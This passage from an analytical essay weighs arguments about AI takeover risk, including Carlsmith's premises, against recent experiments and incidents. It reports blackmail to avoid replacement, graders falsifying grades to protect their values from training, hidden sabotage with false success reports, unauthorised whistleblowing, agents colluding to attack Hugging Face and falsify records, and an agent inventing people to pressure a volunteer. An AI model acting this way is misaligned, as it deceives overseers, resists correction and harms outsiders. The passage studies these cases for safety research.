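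This shows that irreversible failure doesn't have to be sudden. But Microsoft is a reassuring example partly because it consists of people. Its employees can resign, talk to journalists and testify in court, and they have families outside the company. A million copies of one AI model might not have these divided loyalties. Microsoft's conduct also doesn't show what it would do if it could defeat every government.

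As evidence from AI itself, Barnett and colleagues cite OpenAI, which made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and correcting the problems that appeared. This is evidence that iteration works for faults people can see, but weaker evidence that it works for faults a system has a reason to conceal.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

In Asterisk, Collier argues that the book depends on AI going very quickly from below human ability to far above it, yet gives this idea only two sentences in its introduction. She thinks people will get more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but that it has spent years there.

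Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a fast rise. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another part of the supplement, he and Soares say their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". They argue that however slowly AI improves, power will keep passing to it until some collection of AI systems could take the planet's resources. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a writer imagines a smooth rise and a fairly kind superintelligence but still guesses that most biological humans would die out some 10 to 80 years later, unless someone had fully solved alignment first.

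Yudkowsky is right that a slow rise in AI capability can end in an irreversible loss. But a slow rise also makes that loss much less certain, as Collier argues, because developers would have years to improve their methods on systems that increasingly resembled the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can remain nearly certain of failure only if they have reason to expect a sudden jump, or some other reason to think those years wouldn't help.

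The essay *Foom & Doom 1* defends a jump more fully. It predicts a new kind of AI that might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, so nobody would use it widely before it could take over. A commenter replies that even a new kind of AI should take time to pass through the human range. Someone with a far larger cluster, the commenter argues, would probably have used the same approach to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. If so, the world would get some notice, though perhaps not much.

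### When systems wait

An AI can start misbehaving suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. One commenter on the *non-review* imagines an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. It acts only when that chance reaches a threshold, say on day 23, so its developers see nothing wrong for the first 22 days.

However, an attempt with a 23 per cent chance of success fails more than three times in four, and a failed attempt would give people strong evidence of the danger and a reason to stop. A gradual rise therefore helps more if dangerous systems act early. The threshold calculated earlier implies that an AI that expects little from human control may try while it is still likely to fail. An AI that is almost satisfied with human control waits until it is likely to succeed, and people would then probably get no second chance. Making systems nearly safe could therefore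 reduce the number of warnings as well as the number of attempts.

Companies replace their models often, which might push a dangerous model to act before it is replaced. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this possibility with a story about captive dragons that grow up slowly, look at one another, nod, and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons mature. Barak makes the more useful objection that a model would have to care about its successors' success as if it were its own and hide this perfectly, although today's systems do nothing perfectly.

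Another commenter suggests a case that would not require perfection. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above one level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only systems that are worse at hiding their intentions, but their methods would have to work on systems that are better at it. Barak agrees that such concealment is among the hardest problems to study, but thinks researchers can still learn from current models. The worry has some basis, since some models already behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

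### When developers race

Even clear warnings help only if people respond to them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. Barak doubts this comparison because he expects growing harms before the top rung. Yet he accepts that humanity could have many chances and miss them all, which could happen if companies continue despite the warnings.

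Gradual progress in AI could even make people less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contrasts it with the first atomic bomb and the particle colliders at CERN, where people had a definite step to consider before taking it. Gradual progress has no such step, so researchers may make each small advance without examining it closely. A defender of the pessimistic view, in the discussion of *The Problem*, agrees that slower progress would give people a better chance of controlling AI, but thinks it might still be too fast and sloppy to save them.

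Racing to build AI makes people less likely to collect early evidence or act on it, though such evidence is still relevant. Rules, inspections and agreements can make them more likely to do both. Someone who expects disaster because of racing should be less pessimistic if companies and governments learn to slow down.

### Checkpoints

Some critics think that people will have plenty of chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument as a series of premises. On this view, a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people could stop it at each one. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or turn it off.

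Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by every checkpoint after the first. A superintelligence could make money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into weapons systems without anyone granting it access. It could also copy itself to many locations before anyone tried to switch it off. The first checkpoint, declining to build it, is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and competition encourages companies to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

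Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on how they define superintelligence. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours in planning and persuasion will, almost by definition, find ways round our obstacles. But there may be checkpoints before AI reaches that level. An AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at running a power station still needs people, and so do the laboratories that house it. The refusal to pause in 2023 also came before any serious accident, so it is limited evidence of what companies would do after one.

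### "With today's techniques"

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader than the claim Yudkowsky and Soares usually defend. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz says they mean that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* expresses much sympathy for a qualified claim like this, but objects that the book often states or implies the unqualified one.

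The qualification matters because developers test and correct weaker systems in order to find better techniques. If they do this successfully for ten years, their methods may no longer count as today's, and the qualified claim could then be true without applying to them. To defend the title as it stands, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that no method people could develop in time would work. The lack of good methods now does not show that.

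The strength of the claim also affects what people should do about it. Transformer's *Book Review* observes that if there may be no warning before superintelligence, it could be sensible to shut everything down now, since the next training run might be the fatal one. Someone who expects warnings could instead make continued development depend on passing certain tests, without thinking the risk is small. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that the book does not argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and that he was not arguing against one.

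## What the behaviour of existing AI systems shows

Some AI systems already make plans, use tools and work for hours on their own, so researchers can study their behaviour directly instead of relying on analogies with gorillas or space probes. Developers will probably train the next generation in much the same way. Today's models are therefore a closer comparison than anything in biology or engineering, and a few of them have done alarming things.

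Much of the research is about whether models already scheme, that is, covertly pursue their own goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's capability to scheme from its propensity, the tendency to scheme without being instructed to. A novelist, for example, can write a convincing blackmail letter without having any tendency to blackmail people. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise is about propensity, so an experiment supports it only to the extent that the model's behaviour doesn't simply follow from the instructions.

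### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models as assistants in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs.

Bostrom's argument about survival predicts this kind of blackmail, but Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario was largely responsible for it. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that it ruled out other ways of reaching the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. The test therefore shows that a model can turn to blackmail without being told to, but gives little idea of how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

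In another version, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the model had been playing a villain for the researchers, we might expect more blackmail in the runs it judged to be tests. But a model's remarks about its situation may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

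Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also report that when researchers suppressed the signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, although suppressing such signals can also have unintended effects.

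### Graders that change the mark

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade the output of other models, and the grades can determine what future models learn. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a grader would change its verdict because of what would happen next. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on moral grounds to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to help run mass surveillance. The grader had to judge whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

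In the standard prompt, the researchers warned that Anthropic would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" as negative examples in training, so an honest grade would make future models less likely to refuse. In a second prompt, they reversed the warning, so that a "compliant" mark would have that effect instead. They also tried a stricter definition of compliance and, separately, an option to decline. The table shows how often two Claude models wrongly marked the refusals as compliant, in 90 attempts per cell.

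| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest grade would discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Warning reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Original warning, stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Original warning, option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

Opus 4.8 gave 67 wrong grades under the original warning and 3 under the reversed one. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so ordinary misreading cannot explain the difference. Some models also wrote out their reasoning. One Sonnet 4.6 grader objected that an honest grade would push future models towards obeying operators who wanted to watch political dissidents.

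Ambiguity explains part of the result. Without any warning, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong grade in 27.8 per cent of attempts, and graders in this condition often treated a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. The stricter definition removed most of the errors, but Mythos Preview then gave no usable grade about three-quarters of the time, usually because it refused. Anthropic's guidelines allow a model to refuse openly but not to influence its own training without permission. A false grade is especially hard to excuse when the model could have refused.

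This experiment bears on whether AI systems want anything, which critics of Yudkowsky and Soares had doubted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI for general skill leads it to want things. They say a robotaxi that can reach the airport in any city must in some sense want to get there. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, replied that such a system might find a new route for the same reason a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. The reviewer has since added a note saying the grading results suggest that models are beginning to guide their actions by the consequences they anticipate, which he calls a gesture towards having a goal.

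That is a reasonable change of mind. A chess program also chooses moves by their consequences, but that is its job. The graders were supposed to describe a transcript, and they instead based the description on the effects it would have. Something similar happened when researchers asked Claude models for numerical estimates that would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. The estimates shifted with the cause, although the user had asked for the most accurate figure. In the discussion of *Value leakage*, one of the researchers accepts that the models may partly have been giving users the answer they seemed to want. The bias was smaller but still present when the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity.

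The graders were defending values that most people would recognise and that Anthropic had largely intended, so the results are poor evidence that training produces bizarre goals. They are better evidence for the alignment difficulty premise, because developers need honest measurements to correct a model, and a model that falsifies measurements to protect its values would also do so when those values were mistaken. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong grades (11.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example). But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, so this comparison doesn't show that the other models are more honest in general.

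### Sabotage and obedience

In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, each model played an AI research agent whose managers had overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one of these, it secretly made the experiment do nothing, reported success, and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked precise questions. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, in one of 20 runs. Several models interfered openly, including Sonnet 4.6 in 11 runs.

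Twenty runs are too few to give a precise rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini's rate of hidden sabotage is about 34 to 74 per cent, and a model that never did this in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, partly by trying them on Gemini. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, so it may have treated the scenario as fiction.

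In a simulation about fraud, a company founder asked an agent to help close his business and tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. These models were mostly doing as the user asked, so this is evidence about misuse, not power-seeking. In other runs, GPT-5.5 noticed the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, it should have refused to help but not contacted the investors on its own initiative.

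Both faults matter because a simple correction for one can make the other worse. Training a model to act on its moral judgement might make it less complicit in fraud but more prone to sabotage, and training it to obey might do the reverse. Most of the models in these tests often avoided both faults, so this is clearly possible, but developers have not yet made it reliable.

### When narrow training has wide effects

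Other experiments examine how misconduct arises. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it hostile in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) find that the effect is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another well. They also tested whether a different training schedule could teach the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that the problem does not come from an unlucky choice of schedule.

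They also found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training helped to predict how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards. This is a small piece of evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict", though predicting which questions will lead to badly behaved answers is much easier than predicting what a superintelligence would want.

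Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tests. CyberScoop quotes the researchers' concern that such models "may develop reward-related goals and pursue them in other situations". A goal of getting high scores would be unintended, and would result directly from how developers train models.

### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI's agents showed something like this interest outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into practice software through a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging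 Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data.

Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to find the answers, which the group already knew how to produce. They believed the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The agents sought information, access and help from one another, and some joined in after noting that the attack lay outside their task. This behaviour is unintended power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, although it did far less damage than the trillion dollars he uses as a benchmark. It also supports Bostrom's reasoning, because the goal of passing a test was enough to make information, access and help useful. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. Grace argues that a goal limited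 to one short task gives an agent little reason to seek power, but this is less reassuring if agents adopt the goals of a group that outlasts them.

The incident is also evidence about whether AI systems would resist another system's misconduct. On 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board took part in the attack. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions one agent that declined because it considered the activity malicious.

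The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A LessWrong commenter calls the terms of access extremely restrictive. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to falsify their own records to fool the scorer. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

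Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found misconduct by AI agents in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

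Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. We can't treat 9 in 43 as a general rate, because most of the actions formed a single line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters, allowed internet access and given no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

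*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would hate. The name fits both incidents, because people had set the agents a difficult task and the agents pursued it by means that nobody had approved. We can explain both incidents without supposing that a model had a secret plan or any ill will towards people.

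### Alien or human

Yudkowsky and Soares see such misconduct as a sign of "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. They cite blackmail, cheating and antisemitism and, according to Barnett and colleagues, also a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively and conversations that drove vulnerable people into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares add that models behave very strangely when people give them bizarre inputs designed to confuse them, and think a more capable AI might behave strangely when its circumstances change.

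Barnett and colleagues find the listed cases more consistent with "human drives", and they see little reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligence's inputs in order to confuse it. They also point out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent. They argue that if superintelligent people would be acceptable, superintelligent AI systems with similar morals should be too.

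The Hugging Face incident supports each side in part. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents pressing one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way" and says they were often excited to discover other agents. But the agents also spent days attacking a company to satisfy a grader that did not exist, which few people would do. This aim seems to have come from their training. Models learn how people talk and organise from human writing, so their behaviour can look familiar whatever its purpose.

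Human drives in an AI system would be only partly reassuring, since the Spaniards who conquered Mexico had them too. A person's morals also operate within limits such as fatigue, fear of prison and the need for other people's help, and a system that could copy itself might have none of these limits. If AI systems have roughly human values, extinction by indifferent machines becomes less likely, but ordinary abuse of power remains just as likely. We would know more about what to watch for, though, because people have long experience of human misconduct.

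### Role-play and the talking apes

Another possibility is that models have no stable drives and behave badly because researchers give them a role that calls for it. Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, support this reading with an analogy of their own, to early research on ape language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar successes, and many believed that people would soon talk to apes.

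The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared this hope until he recorded all the exchanges with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim with the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive, ungrammatical demand for an orange. The researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often such signs would occur by chance, or whether the apes were just signing until someone fed them.

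Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. In another study, researchers counted a model as cheating at chess if it made a strange move that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, but might just have been a bad move. OpenAI's o3 clearly tried to alter the board in 74 per cent of games, so the criticism weakens some results more than others.

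The most useful suggestion from Summerfield and colleagues is to change an experiment's story but keep its structure. Researchers often tell a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Suppose they instead told it to recommend one dessert and then said that another was better. If its answers were inconsistent just as often, the first experiment would have shown only that models respond erratically to conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly and be harmless offstage.

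Bartha's test also applies to this analogy. The critical factor is that the experimenters' cues produce the behaviour. This is probably true of the blackmail test, where the researchers arranged the scene around that behaviour. The analogy fits the grading experiment less well. Those researchers changed one sentence and counted the results, as Terrace would have wanted. The warning was a cue, but it did not tell the models to grade dishonestly. The analogy fits the July incidents least well, because nobody had given the agents a role that involved attacking Hugging Face or deceiving a volunteer. Summerfield and his colleagues published their criticism a year before these events. In 2026 AISI called its own incident the clearest case it had seen of such risks appearing in the real world without specific prompting.

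Role-play may still have contributed. AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and its analysis so far has found evidence on both sides. But the volunteer was real whatever the agent believed. An agent that harms real people because it thinks they are fictional is still dangerous, though for a different reason than one that intends real harm. If confusion caused the misconduct, developers could reduce it by making tests and real work easier to tell apart. A model with harmful goals, however, could use the same information to misbehave only during real work.

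Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems, unlike apes, are improving fast. Nobody expected later generations of apes to master grammar. A weak or doubtful result in today's models may become clear in next year's, so waiting for very strong evidence carries a risk that it did not carry in ape research.

### Everyday good behaviour

Most of what models do is unremarkable, though misconduct attracts attention. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in many situations that never appeared in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. The large majority of AISI's 122 runs also went as intended.

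Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is poor evidence of its goals, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison the office, but we assume she is being kind unless we see a specific sign that she isn't.

How much good conduct proves depends on how likely a badly motivated system would be to show it. In terms of odds,

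odds of bad goals after good conduct = odds before × (chance of good conduct with bad goals / chance of good conduct with good goals)

Suppose a system with good goals would always behave well, and one with bad goals would have a one-in-ten chance of getting through a year undetected. A year with no observed bad behaviour would then cut the odds of bad goals to a tenth. If a system with bad goals could hide them perfectly, the same year would leave the odds unchanged. Today's models are not good at hiding. Gemini confessed when questioned, and the Hugging Face agents left tens of thousands of messages behind. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right to count ordinary good behaviour as evidence about current models, but it will be weaker evidence as models get better at concealment.

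Anthropic gave its July models a low risk rating, and METR's reviewers accepted it. A model may pose little catastrophic risk because it has good aims, because its safeguards work, or because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. We can infer much about the aims of its successors from a low rating only if the first reason applies.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

All of this evidence comes from systems that could not have taken over the world. Applying it to a superintelligence requires an analogy, just as the gorilla argument does. Existing AI systems are a much better basis for one, because they share a training method and much of their training data with the systems developers are likely to build next. A superintelligence might come from a different method, though, and then much of this advantage would disappear.

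Cotra helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Her personal view is that the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of how it builds new systems. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems.

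Cotra's estimate is useful as a warning from someone who saw the evidence, but "halfway" has no clear meaning because nobody knows how long the path is or whether the next step is as easy as the last. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and she accepts that they made little effort to hide from people. Her projection holds only if later agents do make that effort and OpenAI misses or ignores what follows. OpenAI has a strong reason to look for hidden agents now that it has found some. But Cotra also worries that future agents will cover their tracks better, and that there may not be another warning this clear.

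Barnett and colleagues make the opposite projection, that developers will keep correcting faults as they appear. The grading experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the graders that companies use to find faults may sometimes hide them.

A projection can be pessimistic without assuming that models will behave worse. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a serious attempt to escape control in one task in ten million, or about 36 times a year. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the risk over a year is negligible. If more capable agents make the same number of attempts and each attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. Summerfield and colleagues warn that nobody knows how the propensity to misbehave changes as capability grows, so the rate of attempts might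 rise, or it might fall quickly enough to cancel the effect.

The calculation assumes that a model with a chance to take over the world would misbehave about as often as models do in the tasks people have observed. This is the weakest part of the projection, because the true rate could be lower or higher. A model that cheats on tests might still refuse to seize power, as many students who cheat would. Good behaviour over many years is also weak evidence, since the model might never have had an opportunity worth taking, just as Bob didn't when he was mock dictator of a town.

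## Which premises the conclusion depends on most

Experiments and incidents involving today's models mainly provide evidence about two of Carlsmith's six premises, alignment difficulty and power-seeking. The more the conclusion depends on those two premises, the more this evidence should change estimates of the overall risk.

### Carlsmith's estimates

In 2021 Carlsmith put a probability on each premise, supposing each time that the earlier ones were true. He gave possibility 65 per cent, incentives 80, alignment difficulty 40, power-seeking 65, disempowerment 40 and catastrophe 95. Multiplying them gives

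0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent. He would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there were no strong incentives to do so. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, in a note that doesn't say which premises he had revised.

He put the probability that alignment would be difficult at only 40 per cent, partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. To fake good behaviour, a system would also have to care about being deployed and escape detection, and he thought that combination was fairly specific. He expected companies to get warnings before any very damaging power-seeking failure and to have strong reasons to avoid one. He also thought that even a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six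 Hurricane Katrinas, would fall very far short of disempowering everyone.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also had a general doubt about the whole picture, which he called "a very specific way things could go", and noted that the people he discussed it with most were unusually worried about AI.

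### Why the total is not enough

Halving any one factor halves the product. The total falls from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent if the probability for alignment difficulty drops from 40 to 20 per cent, or if the probability for catastrophe drops from 95 to 47.5 per cent. We therefore can't work out from the multiplication which premise matters most.

Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the overall risk at about 2 per cent, for opposite reasons. One gave the possibility premise 10 per cent and the power-seeking premise 95 per cent, while the other gave them 90 and 10 per cent. Learning that APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070 would multiply the first reviewer's estimate by ten and hardly change the second's.

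A premise is *load-bearing* if it is seriously in doubt and the conclusion's probability depends heavily on whether it is true. To find the load-bearing premises, we need to know how much informed people disagree about each one, how good the evidence for it is, and whether other premises depend on it.

The table below changes the probability of one premise at a time and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the other five. The low and high values are illustrative, but the reviewers' figures were further apart.

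| Premise | Low value | Total risk | High value | Total risk | High total divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 1.9% | 75% | 9.6% | 5 |
| Power-seeking | 30% | 2.4% | 90% | 7.1% | 3 |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 2.6% | 90% | 11.6% | 4.5 |

The total is 0.4 per cent with all three premises at their low values and 30 per cent with all three at their high values. So two people can differ by a factor of almost 70 without either holding an extreme view on any single step.

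Raising the probabilities of the other premises would increase the total less. The premises about possibility and incentives look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, since companies now sell systems that make plans and work for hours. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a total of 9.9 per cent. Raising the probability of the catastrophe premise from 95 to 100 per cent makes almost no difference.

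A range may also describe the state of knowledge better than a single figure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one face has a star and that three others might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, not from chance. If so, a decision-maker learns more from "between 0.4 and 30 per cent" than from "5 per cent".

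### Two premises with one support

The table treats the premises as independent, but Thorstad points out that the usual arguments for alignment difficulty and for power-seeking both appeal to instrumental convergence. Advocates use it to predict power-seeking, and they also expect alignment to be difficult because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that instrumental convergence holds in the strong form the argument needs. If it does, she gives alignment difficulty 70 per cent and power-seeking 70 per cent. If it doesn't, she gives them 10 and 30. Then

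P(both premises) = 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.26

This matches Carlsmith's 0.40 × 0.65, so with his other figures her total is also 5.1 per cent. Her total falls to 0.6 per cent if she becomes sure that the strong form is false, and rises to 9.7 per cent if she becomes sure that it is true. These totals differ by a factor of 16, much more than changing any single premise produced in the table. If she had changed only alignment difficulty, to 10 per cent, and left power-seeking at 65 per cent, her total would have fallen only to 1.3 per cent.

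In this example, the conclusion depends more on the shared claim, strong instrumental convergence, than on either premise that uses it. But alignment difficulty has other support. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal, and that result doesn't depend on whether power is useful for most goals. Refuting strong instrumental convergence would therefore weaken the premise that alignment is difficult without removing it.

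The premises about power-seeking and disempowerment are also linked, because both depend on how well people respond to warnings. If people have let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, they have probably ignored some warnings already, which makes them less likely to stop what follows. Anyone estimating the chance of disempowerment therefore has to imagine that situation rather than the present one.

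### Whether multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky calls a common mistake in such estimates the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who breaks a claim into many steps, and gives each a modest-sounding probability, can make almost anything look unlikely. Carlsmith accepts that his method has three weaknesses of this sort:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true, so they may treat related premises as if they were independent.
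- They are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise drags the total down.
- The conclusion can be true even if some premises are false.

The second weakness can have a large effect. If ten steps should each be given a probability of 99 per cent, their combined probability is about 90 per cent. A cautious person who never gives any step more than 90 per cent would arrive at about 35 per cent at most.

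Real estimates show signs of this kind of gap. Kokotajlo also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and his figures for the six premises multiply to about 44 per cent, yet he put the overall risk at 65 per cent. He may have been counting catastrophes that the premises leave out, so the gap doesn't prove that multiplication misled him.

Carlsmith tested his estimate by shortening the argument to three premises. He gave 65 per cent to APS systems being possible, 35 per cent to aligned systems being much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive, and 20 per cent to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to his original estimate. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to make the two versions agree. He adds that an argument with few premises can hide how many things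 have to happen for it to be right. There is good reason to distrust a low total that comes from multiplying many middling probabilities, but that doesn't show what the total should be.

### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four kinds of ways humanity might survive. The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or if people ban the research that would make it so. The second fails if extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

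Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail:

P(destruction) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban) × P(harmful goals) × P(failed oversight)

where each probability supposes that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true when its turn comes, the risk is about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the risk is 41 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 66.

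This method also multiplies probabilities, so it can mislead in the same way. Someone who keeps adding ways to survive, and gives each a modest chance, will lower the estimated risk. But with this method, optimists have to say which story they are relying on. A person who has general doubts about Carlsmith's premises may still be unable to name a survival story they find likely.

Soares objected, in his comments on Carlsmith's report, that survival requires many things to go right. If five things must all go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, humanity has only a 33 per cent chance of surviving. His calculation differs from that of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne because they treat the ways to survive as alternatives, while he treats them as joint requirements.

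Each treatment is right about some of the cases. A worldwide ban would be enough by itself for as long as it lasted. But "AI has safe goals" may stand for a long list of successes, because if one company makes its systems safe and another doesn't, the second company's systems are still dangerous. It then matters a great deal whether the safe systems could restrain the dangerous ones, which is a question about disempowerment.

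### Where informed people disagree

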